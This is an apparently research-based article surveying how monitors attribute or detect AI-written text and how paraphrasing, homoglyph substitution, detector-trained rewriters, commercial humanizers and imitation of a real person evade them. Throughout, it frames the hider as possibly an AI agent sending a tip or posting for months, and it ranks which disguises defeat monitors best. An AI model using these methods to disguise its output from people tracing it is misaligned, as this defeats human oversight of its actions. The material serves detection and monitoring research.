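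The classifier was less accurate on shorter text. Given full answers that had been paraphrased and stripped, all of which had at least 400 words in this test, it was right about 50% of the time. Given only 50 words of an answer, which is still more than the Philadelphia tip contained, it was right about 22% of the time if the words came from the beginning or the middle, and 27% if they came from the end.

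### Closely related models

The eight models came from different laboratories or at least different product lines. A monitor may also want to know which release or size of a model wrote a text, and here there is less evidence to lose. Modarres and colleagues gave the classifier pairs of related models, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Pair | Raw text | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|
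| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 63.8% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 68.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B | 74.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and its student Gemma 2 2B | 76.9% | 62.8% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B | 99.7% | 83.1% |

After the disguise, two sizes of the same Llama release were nearly impossible to tell apart. Some related models are easier to separate, at least before any disguise. The classifier distinguished Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 in 82.9% of raw texts.

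The students in the table were easier to distinguish from their teachers than most Llama models were from each other. This is consistent with the finding that detectors mistake students for their teachers, because a classifier with samples from both can pick up the remaining differences. A monitor who has to tell Claude from a model that imitates it should therefore collect samples from the imitator too.

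Models that differ only by light fine-tuning are the hardest to tell apart. The researchers trained small adapters for mathematics on two open models and varied each adapter's strength. On undisguised text, word counts distinguished the adapted models from the originals 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. They distinguished one adapter strength from the next about 52% of the time for Llama and 57% for Qwen.

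### A detector that has never met the disguise

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, the researchers recomputed the classifier's features for every version of the text and apparently trained it on the same version they tested it on. If so, its 71.9% score on paraphrases assumes that a monitor already has paraphrased samples from every candidate model, which a real monitor may not have.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested a monitor who has only ordinary samples. Seven models wrote short texts about financial risks, and several classifiers learned to tell the models apart from these originals. Other language models then rewrote the texts in four ways. They translated them into another language and back, paraphrased them, rewrote them to make stylometry harder, or changed their register to that of the risk sections in American companies' annual reports. The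 rewriting model had no access to the classifiers or their training data and produced only one version of each text. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The last two columns give the accuracy after Armstrong retrained the character-based classifier with rewritten texts:

| Version of the text | Word counts | Fine-tuned encoder | Character counts | Retrained on all four rewrites | Retrained on the other three only |
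|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated and back | 96.7% | 78.7% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Rewritten to defeat stylometry | 46.9% | 48.9% | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Changed to another register | 29.0% | 9.4% | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |

The word-based classifier was right on 98.7% of the original texts and the encoder on 96.0%. Translating the texts into another language and back lowered the word-based classifier's accuracy only slightly, presumably because most of the words came back unchanged. Paraphrasing roughly halved the accuracy of all three classifiers.

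An explicit attempt to defeat the monitor's stylometry lowered accuracy by only about six points more than an ordinary paraphrase did. The rewriter had no way to identify which habits the classifiers relied on, so it changed roughly what any paraphraser changes. Changing the register was much more effective against two of the classifiers, probably because it replaces vocabulary and sentence patterns throughout. The encoder was right less often than chance, so it must have been systematically assigning texts to the wrong models.

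Retraining reversed nearly all of the damage. It raised accuracy on paraphrases from 51.0% to 99.8%, which would have been impossible if paraphrasing had erased the evidence. The rewritten texts still differed by source, but a classifier trained on originals had given those differences the wrong weight. Even training on other kinds of rewriting helped. Classifiers trained on the three kinds not being tested were right 99.8% of the time on paraphrases and 83.4% on the change of register.

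A monitor may not be able to count on such figures. As Armstrong points out, all four disguises are rewrites by language models, so success on one that was missing from the training data doesn't show much about how well a classifier would handle a new kind of disguise. The paraphrases also came from a model of a different family than the source. If different sources had different rewriters, a retrained classifier could have succeeded partly by recognizing the rewriter. And the texts were all about one narrow subject, on which a model may be as consistent in what it mentions as in its style, and a paraphrase preserves what it mentions.

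The benefit of retraining can also be much smaller on unfamiliar material. In *mdok of KInIT*, Macko (2025) describes an entry to a contest in detecting machine-generated text. A fine-tuned detector had an almost perfect AUROC on the contest's validation texts but 0.65 on a mixture of 18 other datasets. A version trained more robustly, including on some deliberately disguised texts, reached 0.70 on the mixture.

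### When the detector may decline to answer

Because a careful monitor would prefer no answer to a wrong one, Armstrong also tested conformal prediction, in which the detector lists every source it cannot rule out. The possible sources were the seven models and "human". Armstrong set the threshold for ruling out a source so that, on undisguised text, the list would contain the true source about 95% of the time. A list with exactly one entry counts as a verdict, and any other list, including an empty one, counts as an abstention.

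| Version of the text | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts, as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| Translated and back | 72.7% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrased | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Rewritten to defeat stylometry | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Changed to another register | 54.7% | 40.8% |

The detector abstained on about 94% of paraphrases and almost never named the wrong source. However, it named the true source for only about 5.5% of them, while classifiers that had to choose one of the seven models were right about half the time. The detector's shortlist of possible sources was little help when it abstained, because the list contained the true source for only 5.5% of all paraphrases, and nearly all of these were ones it had already identified correctly.

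The safeguard failed when the register changed. The detector gave a verdict on 54.7% of the texts, and about three in four of these verdicts were wrong (40.8% of all texts). For the worst-affected source model, 85.7% of all texts got a wrong verdict. The 95% guarantee holds only if new texts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and disguised texts do not. An abstaining detector still measures how closely a text resembles each known source, so if a disguise happens to make the text closely resemble another source, the detector names that source instead of abstaining.

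The detector worked better on unfamiliar models than on disguised text. When Armstrong tested it on undisguised texts by five models it had never seen, the detector separated them from texts by the known models with an AUROC of at least 0.97. So a detector that recognizes new models well may still fail badly when a known model changes its register.

### Why the two studies differ

After a full paraphrase, the best classifier was right 71.9% of the time in the study by Modarres and colleagues and about 54.7% of the time in Armstrong's, even though Armstrong's classifier had one fewer candidate to choose from and was much more accurate before paraphrasing. Most of this gap is explained by the training data. Armstrong's classifiers were trained only on original texts, and when they were also trained on paraphrases, they did far better than those of Modarres and colleagues.

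Armstrong's results were probably so much better because of the material. Armstrong had 16,384 texts from each model, all on financial risk and written to similar prompts. Modarres and colleagues had about 640 training answers per model, on everything from explanations to short stories. The differences between models are easier for a classifier to learn when topic and format stay the same. This also explains why accuracy on untouched text was 98.7% in Armstrong's study and 81.4% in Modarres and colleagues'.

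The two studies also used different rewrites. The paraphraser in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* had to preserve tone and formality, whereas the most damaging rewrite in the other study changed both. A monitor therefore needs to know what kind of disguise to expect and whether samples of it exist for every candidate. The trace mostly survives a rewrite by a language model if the monitor has such samples. Otherwise, half or more of the attributions may be wrong, and the monitor has no direct way to tell which ones.

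Neither study tested disguised text from models newer than the detector. Ko and colleagues measured how much worse detectors do on newer models, but they used undisguised text. Someone who uses a recently released model and has its output paraphrased would benefit from both effects.

### Why "a machine wrote it" can outlast "this machine wrote it"

None of Armstrong's rewrites noticeably affected detection. A simple classifier based on word counts separated the machine texts from human ones with an AUROC above 0.9999 on every version, including the one where attribution fell to 29.0%.

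This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the human and machine texts were different kinds of writing. The human texts were paragraphs from companies' annual reports from 2019 or earlier, while the machine texts were summaries. A classifier could have separated the two perfectly by recognizing summaries, even after any amount of paraphrasing. The human texts were also at least several years older, so they could not mention recent events. To show that detection survives a disguise, a test would need to compare texts that people and models wrote for the same task.

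Detection should still be more durable than attribution. When one language model rewords another's text, the result is still machine-written. The rewriter may cover up the source's habits, but it adds its own, which also differ from human ones. These new habits are misleading evidence for attribution because they point to the wrong model, but they are as useful for detection as the source's habits.

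The differences between models are also smaller than the difference between models and people. Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, trained one classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's essays from human ones and another to distinguish ChatGPT's essays from those of GPT4All, an open chatbot. The first classifier learned its task much faster. When the researchers plotted the features of all the essays, the human essays clustered separately, while those of many models overlapped. A disguise that changes a text's features slightly can easily make it resemble another model's writing without bringing it close to human writing.

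*CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025), a benchmark in seven Central European languages, offers better evidence than the annual reports because its human and machine texts cover the same genres, news and social media. Macko and Kopal had a language model paraphrase texts without any information about the detectors. The detectors they had fine-tuned on German, Hungarian and Polish text did slightly better on the paraphrases than on the originals. The best one's AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.985, as one would expect if the paraphraser added machine-like patterns of its own.

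Fast-DetectGPT, however, fell from 0.800 to 0.707, and Binoculars from 0.776 to 0.710. In Hungarian, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.815 to 0.530, little better than guessing. The measuring model here was an older multilingual one, and the paraphraser's wording was evidently less predictable to it. Detection survives if the detector has learned to recognize many kinds of machine writing, but may not if it relies on one number.

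No one in these studies rewrote a text by hand. The argument that rewriting adds machine habits does not apply to a person who uses a model's draft as notes, and it is weaker when the rewriting model has been tuned to evade detectors.

### Synonyms, other languages and look-alike letters

Older tools for hiding authorship change a text less than a language model does, and they also reduce attribution accuracy less. Rao and colleagues tested DA-MTL, their detection and attribution method, on 500 English news texts by eight models from 2023 and earlier. Mutant-X, which replaces words with synonyms, lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 9.0 points, depending on the source model, even though it uses an attribution classifier's score to choose among its changes. Translation into French and back lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 17.0 points.

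Text by GPT-4 was affected most by the synonyms, its score falling from 91.7%, and text by the open model LLaMA-65B was affected most by translation, its score falling from 57.4%. Rao and colleagues note that translation tended to have the most effect on models that were already hard to identify. But with only 500 texts divided among eight models, the differences between individual models may be partly chance.

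DA-MTL is a fine-tuned encoder. In the financial texts, translation lowered another fine-tuned encoder's score by 17 points, but lowered the score of a classifier based on word counts by only two. Encoders may rely more on how sentences fit together, and translation may disturb that more than it disturbs vocabulary. If so, a monitor who suspects translation would benefit from trying the word-count classifier too.

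Writing in another language from the start is a stronger disguise than translating into another language and back. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on eight models' English answers and tested them on answers the same models had written in other languages. Accuracy was 39.0% for Chinese and 34.8% for Persian. Word counts don't transfer between languages, so these classifiers could use only layout, general statistics and embeddings. Accuracy is much higher when the monitor has training samples in the same language. With training and test texts both in Persian, it was 86.4% on raw text and 66.5% on paraphrased and stripped text, compared with 55.9% for paraphrased and stripped text in English.

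For detection, the broadest comparison of blind disguises is still *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2024). They applied ten disguises to news texts in 11 languages and tested 37 detectors. The disguises were two translation systems, three paraphrasers and five kinds of small edits. All ten got some texts past some detectors, but a plain paraphrase by ChatGPT was not effective, and some of the other methods left the text hard to read or changed its language. Retraining the detectors on disguised texts helped in most cases, as it did for attribution. The models used for writing and paraphrasing are several generations old, so the study's rankings matter more than its exact scores.

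The most effective disguise was the homoglyph attack, a crude method that replaces letters with characters that look the same to a reader but have a different computer code. In some languages, it made a detector miss up to 70% of the machine texts it had previously caught. Macko and Kopal found the same in Central European languages, where the attack cut one fine-tuned encoder's AUROC from 0.954 to 0.522 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.800 to 0.082.

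Random guessing would score 0.5, so a score of 0.082 means the detector almost always rated the disguised machine texts as more human than the real human ones. This happens because Fast-DetectGPT treats unpredictable text as human, and text full of strange characters is very hard to predict. A monitor who noticed this could separate the same texts almost perfectly by reversing the scores. A simpler defence is a program that finds characters that don't belong in the language and changes them back before the detector is run. The attack works well only against monitors who haven't prepared for it, and it doesn't change the wording, so the fingerprint remains.

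### When the author is a person

Human authors are a useful comparison because readers can recognize them by their subject matter as well as their style. Desai and colleagues asked frontier models to name the person who wrote a single text, again without a list of candidates or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public.

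To test a defence, they had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts so that the author's style would be less recognizable and the content would stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon then tried to name the authors:

| Texts | Model naming the author | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both models | about 41% | about 15% |
| Public peer reviews | Both models | 21% to 24% | about 15% |
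| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting a paper hardly protected its authors, because a paraphrase still reports all of their own research. To measure how much the subject alone reveals, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, without asking who wrote the paper. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked for the author, it was right for 76%. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in public reviews, where Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

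The private reviews lost the most, probably because a reviewer writes about someone else's paper, so the subject reveals less about the reviewer and identification depends more on style. A language model is usually in a similar position, because it writes about whatever its user asks for, and other models given the same request will cover much the same ground. It has no research career or home town that could still be recognized after a paraphrase. Disguising its style should therefore hide a model better than it hides a well-known person, unless the monitor has paraphrased samples to learn from.

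The difference is larger for famous authors. Opus 5.5 was tested on 34 stories by authors it had rated as very familiar. It named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after each of two rewrites. People who want to stay anonymous may be harder to identify if they let a model write the whole text. Pangram labelled about half of the public reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. But this was not a controlled comparison, because the reviewers who used AI may also have been less well known, and the models had instructions to look for a human author.

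## What happens when a disguise is trained against the detectors?

A hider who can see a detector's score can paraphrase a text many times and discard the versions that fail. If a detector flags nine out of ten paraphrases of a machine text, and each passes or fails independently, a hider who makes 20 has an 88% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9²⁰). The real figure would be lower, because paraphrases of the same text resemble each other. A hider can also use the scores to train a rewriter, which gradually drops whatever patterns trigger the detector.

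A detector's score is an estimate of whether a machine wrote the text, and a search for low scores tends to find texts for which the estimate is wrong. A text that passes may be no closer to human writing than one that fails, and may pass only because of a weakness in that particular detector. It therefore matters a lot whether a disguise tuned against one detector also works against others, which researchers call transfer. The experiments below all measure detection and not attribution, which even blind disguises weaken much more than detection.

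### Rewriters tuned with a detector's scores

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, had a small language model paraphrase machine texts while an open detector, RoBERTa-Large, guided its wording. They then gave the results to eight detectors, seven of which had played no part in the rewriting. The table shows the share of machine texts that each caught at 1% FPR:

| Detector | Undisguised | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
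|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Watermark, changing green list | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Watermark, fixed green list | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

On average, the guided paraphrase cut a detector's catch rate by 88%, compared with 30% for the plain one. That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the eight detectors caught less than a third of the machine texts even before they were disguised. The fall from 76.8% to 14.2% for MAGE, a classifier trained on text from many models, is better evidence, as are the watermark results. Guidance from RoBERTa-Large, which had no information about the watermarks, still damaged them more than plain paraphrasing did, presumably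 because it moved the rewrites further from the original wording.

Cheng and colleagues explain the transfer by arguing that good detectors all learn roughly the same features of human writing, since each must avoid flagging text written by people. A text changed to look more human to one detector therefore looks more human to the others too. The results in the table fit this explanation only partly. RADAR, whose developers had trained it against a paraphraser, separated disguised texts from human ones as well as it did undisguised texts (an AUROC of 0.77 both times), although it caught fewer of the disguised texts at 1% FPR.

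Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many rewrites and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. During training, the rewriter received scores from RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT. Afterwards it wrote a single version of each text without consulting any detector, so a monitor could not have caught it by watching for repeated queries. Ranganath and Ramesh tested it on 14,656 machine texts, again at 1% FPR, and also retested a lighter version of Adversarial Paraphrasing that consulted the detector far less often than the original:

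| Detector | Undisguised | Plain paraphrase | Adversarial Paraphrasing, lighter version | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 20.3% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8% | 14.8% | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | 84.3% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 8.9% |
| Mean | 45.0% | 28.4% | 21.7% | 2.4% |

Binoculars wasn't used in training but failed as completely as the two detectors that were, probably because it measures predictability, as Fast-DetectGPT does. Its AUROC fell to 0.055, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. MAGE, the other detector not used in training, still had an AUROC of 0.89 but missed more than nine in ten disguised texts.

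The four detectors did very badly, with a mean of 2.4%, but they were not a strong panel. RoBERTa was trained to recognise text from GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Binoculars also ran on GPT-2 models. None of the four was a commercial detector, and none was retrained on disguised texts.

### Detectors that the hider has never seen

In practice, whoever disguises a text often has to guess which detector the monitor uses. Two linked contests reproduce this situation. PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, runs one in which teams build detectors. It tells them in *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* that the language models were instructed to change their style. The ELOQUENT lab runs the other, in which teams submit machine texts meant to get past PAN's detectors, without access to those detectors.

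Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a small Llama model against a reduced version of Macko's detector mdok, which stood in for the contest's unseen detectors. The stand-in classified one of the model's 66 test texts as human before training and 65 after. Against the contest's detectors, the trained model came sixth and a variant of it came seventh, in the middle of the ranking. They report that the strongest entries a year earlier used translation and small edits to the text, which need no detector.

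Training accounts for only part of the 98.5%. The system also wrote several versions of each text and kept one that the stand-in scored as human. With a single attempt per text, only 39 of the 66 passed (59.1%). Selecting among versions helps against the detector used for the selection, but it may not help against others.

StealthRL transferred better, perhaps because it was trained against two different kinds of detector and so could not succeed by exploiting the quirks of just one. But the unseen detectors it was tested on were also older than those in the contest, so the two experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the test detectors.

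### A disguise that avoids the machine but resembles no one

So far the hider has mostly faced detectors that measure predictability or that learned from examples of machine text. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, added StyleDetect, which compares a text's style with that of known machine samples. They trained three small open models to write Reddit comments that a chosen detector would score as human, and tested other disguises on comments by a second set of models. These are AUROCs for single comments:

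| Disguise | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first set of models | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| None, second set of models | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Paraphraser built to evade detectors | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
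| Style-transfer model | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and lowered Binoculars' AUROC too. StyleDetect's fell by one point and, more surprisingly, fell by only one point even when the training targeted StyleDetect itself.

Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that "not like a machine" is a poorly defined goal, because each person writes differently and there is no general human style. Training against detectors removes some of the patterns that detectors use, but the model still doesn't write like any actual person. StyleDetect's style representation learned to tell individual people apart, so it picks up the fine differences that remain.

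The training method may partly explain the failure. It could only favour some of a model's own comments over others, and if none of them resembled a real person's writing, there was nothing useful to favour. One method's failure doesn't prove that a hider can't optimise against a style detector.

StyleDetect also had an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, because it used 100 reference samples from the original, undisguised model and they used none. To test whether the samples alone explained its better results, the researchers gave the same 100 to SemDetect, which compares meaning instead of style. SemDetect always did much worse than StyleDetect on the trained models, so the samples alone were not enough. In a further test, apparently on undisguised comments, StyleDetect did nearly as well when its samples came from a different model than the one being tested. A monitor might therefore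 not need to know which model to suspect, but would still need machine-written texts of the right kind.

An AUROC of 0.96 is also weaker evidence than it looks, as the example of the official letters showed. The table doesn't report catch rates, so it is clearer that StyleDetect resists the disguise than that its result on a single comment could justify accusing anyone.

The style-transfer model in the last row lowered StyleDetect's score the most, to 0.87, but it raised Binoculars' score from 0.79 to 0.92. A monitor who ran both detectors would have had a good chance of noticing something.

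### Imitating a particular person

If a disguise fails because the text resembles no one's writing, the hider can imitate a particular person. Rivera Soto and colleagues built a rewriter that imitates a specific human author from samples of their writing, and also trained it to avoid detection.

The researchers tested the rewriter on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog excerpts against nine detectors, three of them versions of StyleDetect. It was the only disguise in the study that evaded all nine on single texts. A repeat with newer models used a version of the AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 1%. On that measure, the strongest detector's score on blog excerpts fell from 0.91 to 0.59, not far above guessing. On student essays, which are longer than the texts the rewriter was trained on, the strongest detector scored between 0.53 and 0.79, depending on how the researchers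 applied the rewriter.

The Reddit comments averaged only 58 tokens, so each one contained few writing habits for the detectors to measure. The detectors regained accuracy when they could pool many texts from the same source.

Imitation may no longer require special training. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) on blog posts, fiction and scientific writing. The Decoder reports that each missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. Epoch AI then gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a few passages by a real author to imitate, and detection rates dropped sharply, even though the models had no feedback from the detectors.

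This seems to contradict one of Rivera Soto and colleagues' results. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite comments in a given person's style, StyleDetect's AUROC stayed at 0.98. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models are probably much better mimics. StyleDetect also had reference samples. Nobody has run the two kinds of detector on the same imitations, so it isn't clear whether the model or the reference samples made more difference.

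### Commercial humanizers against commercial detectors

Most people who want to hide AI writing pay for a humanizer instead of training anything themselves. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an open RoBERTa detector on 1,992 passages in six genres, from news to résumés. The machine passages came from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and it still missed very few after the humanizer StealthGPT had rewritten them. GPTZero and OriginalityAI were susceptible to the humanizer. Pangram was also the only one of the four that could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% without losing its ability to catch AI text, and it stayed largely accurate on undisguised passages of fewer than 50 words.

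The economists tested one humanizer in the summer of 2025. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, for which 11 humanizers had rewritten the same 33 AI texts. Seven commercial detectors then estimated the probability that a person wrote each rewritten text. These estimates averaged 0.13 for the least successful humanizer and 0.96 for the most successful.

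An average of 0.96 means that none of the seven detectors reliably caught this humanizer, because even if six had given every text a perfect 1, the seventh must have averaged 0.72. StealthGPT's average of 0.60 is compatible with one or even two of the seven catching nearly everything. Pangram's resistance in 2025 is therefore consistent with StealthGPT's middling score in 2026, even if neither tool was updated in between.

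*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often classify text from base models as human. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into a helpful assistant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors largely track traces of that later training. They also built a rewriter from base models, without tuning it to any particular detector, and it preserved meaning and evaded commercial detectors better than the alternatives they tried. Someone who understands what a detector measures can therefore evade it without access to its scores.

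### Asking a general-purpose model instead

A monitor could respond by switching to a detector that no humanizer has trained against. Wang and colleagues tried this with Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a set of possible answers. They asked it only whether a human or an AI had produced the text. The test used 92 passages by US federal agencies, AI rewrites of those passages, and the same rewrites after an open humanizer had altered them. All the versions covered the same content, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

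| Detector | AUROC, AI rewrites | AUROC, humanized | Humanized texts caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 | 8% |
| RoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.66 | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 5% |

Humanizing made the text harder for Jev to recognise and easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Those two had done badly on the AI rewrites before humanizing, especially on those by 2026 models, where both scored below 0.4. How well a disguise works depends on the detector, because the disguise changes some features of the text and different detectors measure different ones.

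Jev would need careful calibration before anyone relied on it, because at its natural threshold of 0.5 it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. These false positives also make it hard to interpret Jev's result on the leaderboard's most successful humanizer, where seven commercial detectors failed. Jev gave that humanizer's texts an average AI probability of 0.86, but Wang and colleagues had no human texts of the same genres to compare, so the score may be partly due to Jev's tendency to rate human writing as AI.

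Frontier models are the next detectors to try, since they match Pangram on undisguised text. A model's size and recency evidently matter a great deal. Rivera Soto and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to pick out machine-written Reddit comments, and it did no better than guessing even when the comments were undisguised. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between models' detection accuracy and their general capabilities across 61 models.

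How well a frontier model would detect a disguise trained against it is an open question. Because such a model considers what a text says as well as how it is written, it might be harder to fool through wording alone, but content can mislead it too. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it made this argument about AI prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy on who had written the prose fell from 80% to 35%. The dates themselves were seldom decisive, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of its verdicts on prose or on ideas.

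A frontier model used as a detector also produces a score that a hider can optimise against. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. The low price helps the monitor, but a hider with access to the same model can buy feedback at the same price.

### Why the results are so far apart

Detectors caught only 2.4% of disguised texts in StealthRL, but disguise barely affected the best detector in Jabarian and Imas's study. Much of this difference comes from the choice of detector. StealthRL used open detectors that caught fewer than half of the machine texts even before any disguise. Jabarian and Imas's best detector was a commercial product that made almost no errors on undisguised text, and the open RoBERTa detector in their study was unsuitable for serious use.

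The disguising tools differed just as much. StealthGPT is a general product that has to work for every customer, against whatever detector a teacher or editor uses. StealthRL's rewriter was trained against two of the four detectors later used to test it. Testing a strong detector against a general tool is nearly the opposite experiment from testing a weak detector against a specialised one. Nobody has published the most informative combination, in which a rewriter is trained directly against a current commercial detector and the detector's maker then updates it.

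Updating matters because whichever side updated last has the advantage. A company can collect the output of new humanizers and retrain its detector, while a published detector stays the same after release. *DAMAGE*, a 2025 study that Wang and colleagues cite, examined 19 humanizers and then trained a detector to withstand them, and one of its authors works at Pangram. The makers of humanizers can update their tools too, so any claim that a detector "withstands humanizers" should say when it was tested. Armstrong found that retraining restored nearly all the accuracy lost to blind disguises. It is much less certain that retraining would do so against a hider who then retrains too.

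A detector can also seem robust because it flags everything that a model has rewritten, including people's own work. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested detectors on human texts that had been run through a paraphraser. At thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased ones, Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20%, depending on its measuring model, and RADAR flagged 3%. Whether these flags are errors depends on whether the monitor counts paraphrased human text as machine-written. That definition could decide a misconduct case against a student who ran an essay through a paraphrasing tool.

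### What a disguise costs the hider

The most effective disguises tend to damage the text. Ranganath and Ramesh made evasion the main goal of StealthRL's training, and its rewrites preserved less of the original meaning than plain paraphrases did and were rated lower in quality. To measure meaning, they used a language model to estimate the probability that the original implies the rewrite and the probability of the reverse, then took the lower of the two. This score averaged 0.97 for plain paraphrases and 0.32 for StealthRL. GPT-5-nano rated samples from 1 to 5, giving plain paraphrases 3.8 for quality and 4.1 for similarity to the original, and StealthRL's rewrites 2.5 and 2.6.

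Adversarial Paraphrasing did less harm to text quality. GPT-4o rated its texts 4.5, compared with 4.8 for plain paraphrases. But both studies used language models as judges, which may rate a text highly for its general sense and miss a wrong number.

Commercial humanizers make that kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues tested 11 of them to see whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were sample wordings, which a rewriter can change without making the text false. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. These percentages are rough, because each humanizer had only about 20 relevant texts and the automatic checker was sometimes wrong. Still, an agent that used a humanizer on a message containing an address or an order quantity would run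 a real risk of sending the wrong one.

However, humanizers don't seem to have to lose facts to evade detection. The two least successful humanizers altered details in 55% and 45% of texts, about as often as the rest. Across all 11, the correlation between keeping details and evading detection was −0.46, with a confidence interval that included zero. An open humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in the federal passages, though it reworded most of the quotations despite instructions to leave them unchanged.

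Some disguises make the language poorer. The Llama model that fooled its stand-in detector 98.5% of the time wrote 374 words per text, compared with 551 for the original model. Tommasel and Rodriguez found that it also used a narrower vocabulary and simpler language, and repeated more of its word pairs. A text can score as human on one detector without being well written or even resembling a person's writing.

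A model that imitates a real person also picks up that person's habits, including unwanted ones. In one of Rivera Soto and colleagues' examples, the rewritten version of a polished blender review had three exclamation marks and misspelled "consistency". This style is convincing in an Amazon review but would be less suitable for an agent writing to a bank. That agent would need samples from someone who writes formal letters.

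Disguising text also takes computing time. The imitating rewriter needed about a day of training on eight data-centre processors, and then 5.6 seconds per text on one. A model trained to write undetectable comments directly took 0.55 seconds. For a million messages, a single processor would need roughly 65 days with the rewriter and six with the direct model. That difference would matter to a spammer, but hardly to an agent sending one tip.

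## Does examining many texts together bring the trace back?

An agent that posts comments for months leaves hundreds of texts. Even if each one gets past a detector, a monitor that examines them together may still be able to tell that a model wrote them. One comment is too little text to show that a writing habit is slightly more common in the agent's comments than in people's, but five hundred could be enough. The number needed depends on how much the model's writing differs from human writing.

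### The limit for a single text

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes human and machine writing as two lotteries that draw from every possible text. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. Suppose a model uses a semicolon in 30% of its comments and people use one in 20% of theirs. The difference for the set of comments with a semicolon is 0.1, and TV is also 0.1 if no other set has a larger difference. TV ranges from 0, when the two sources are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both.

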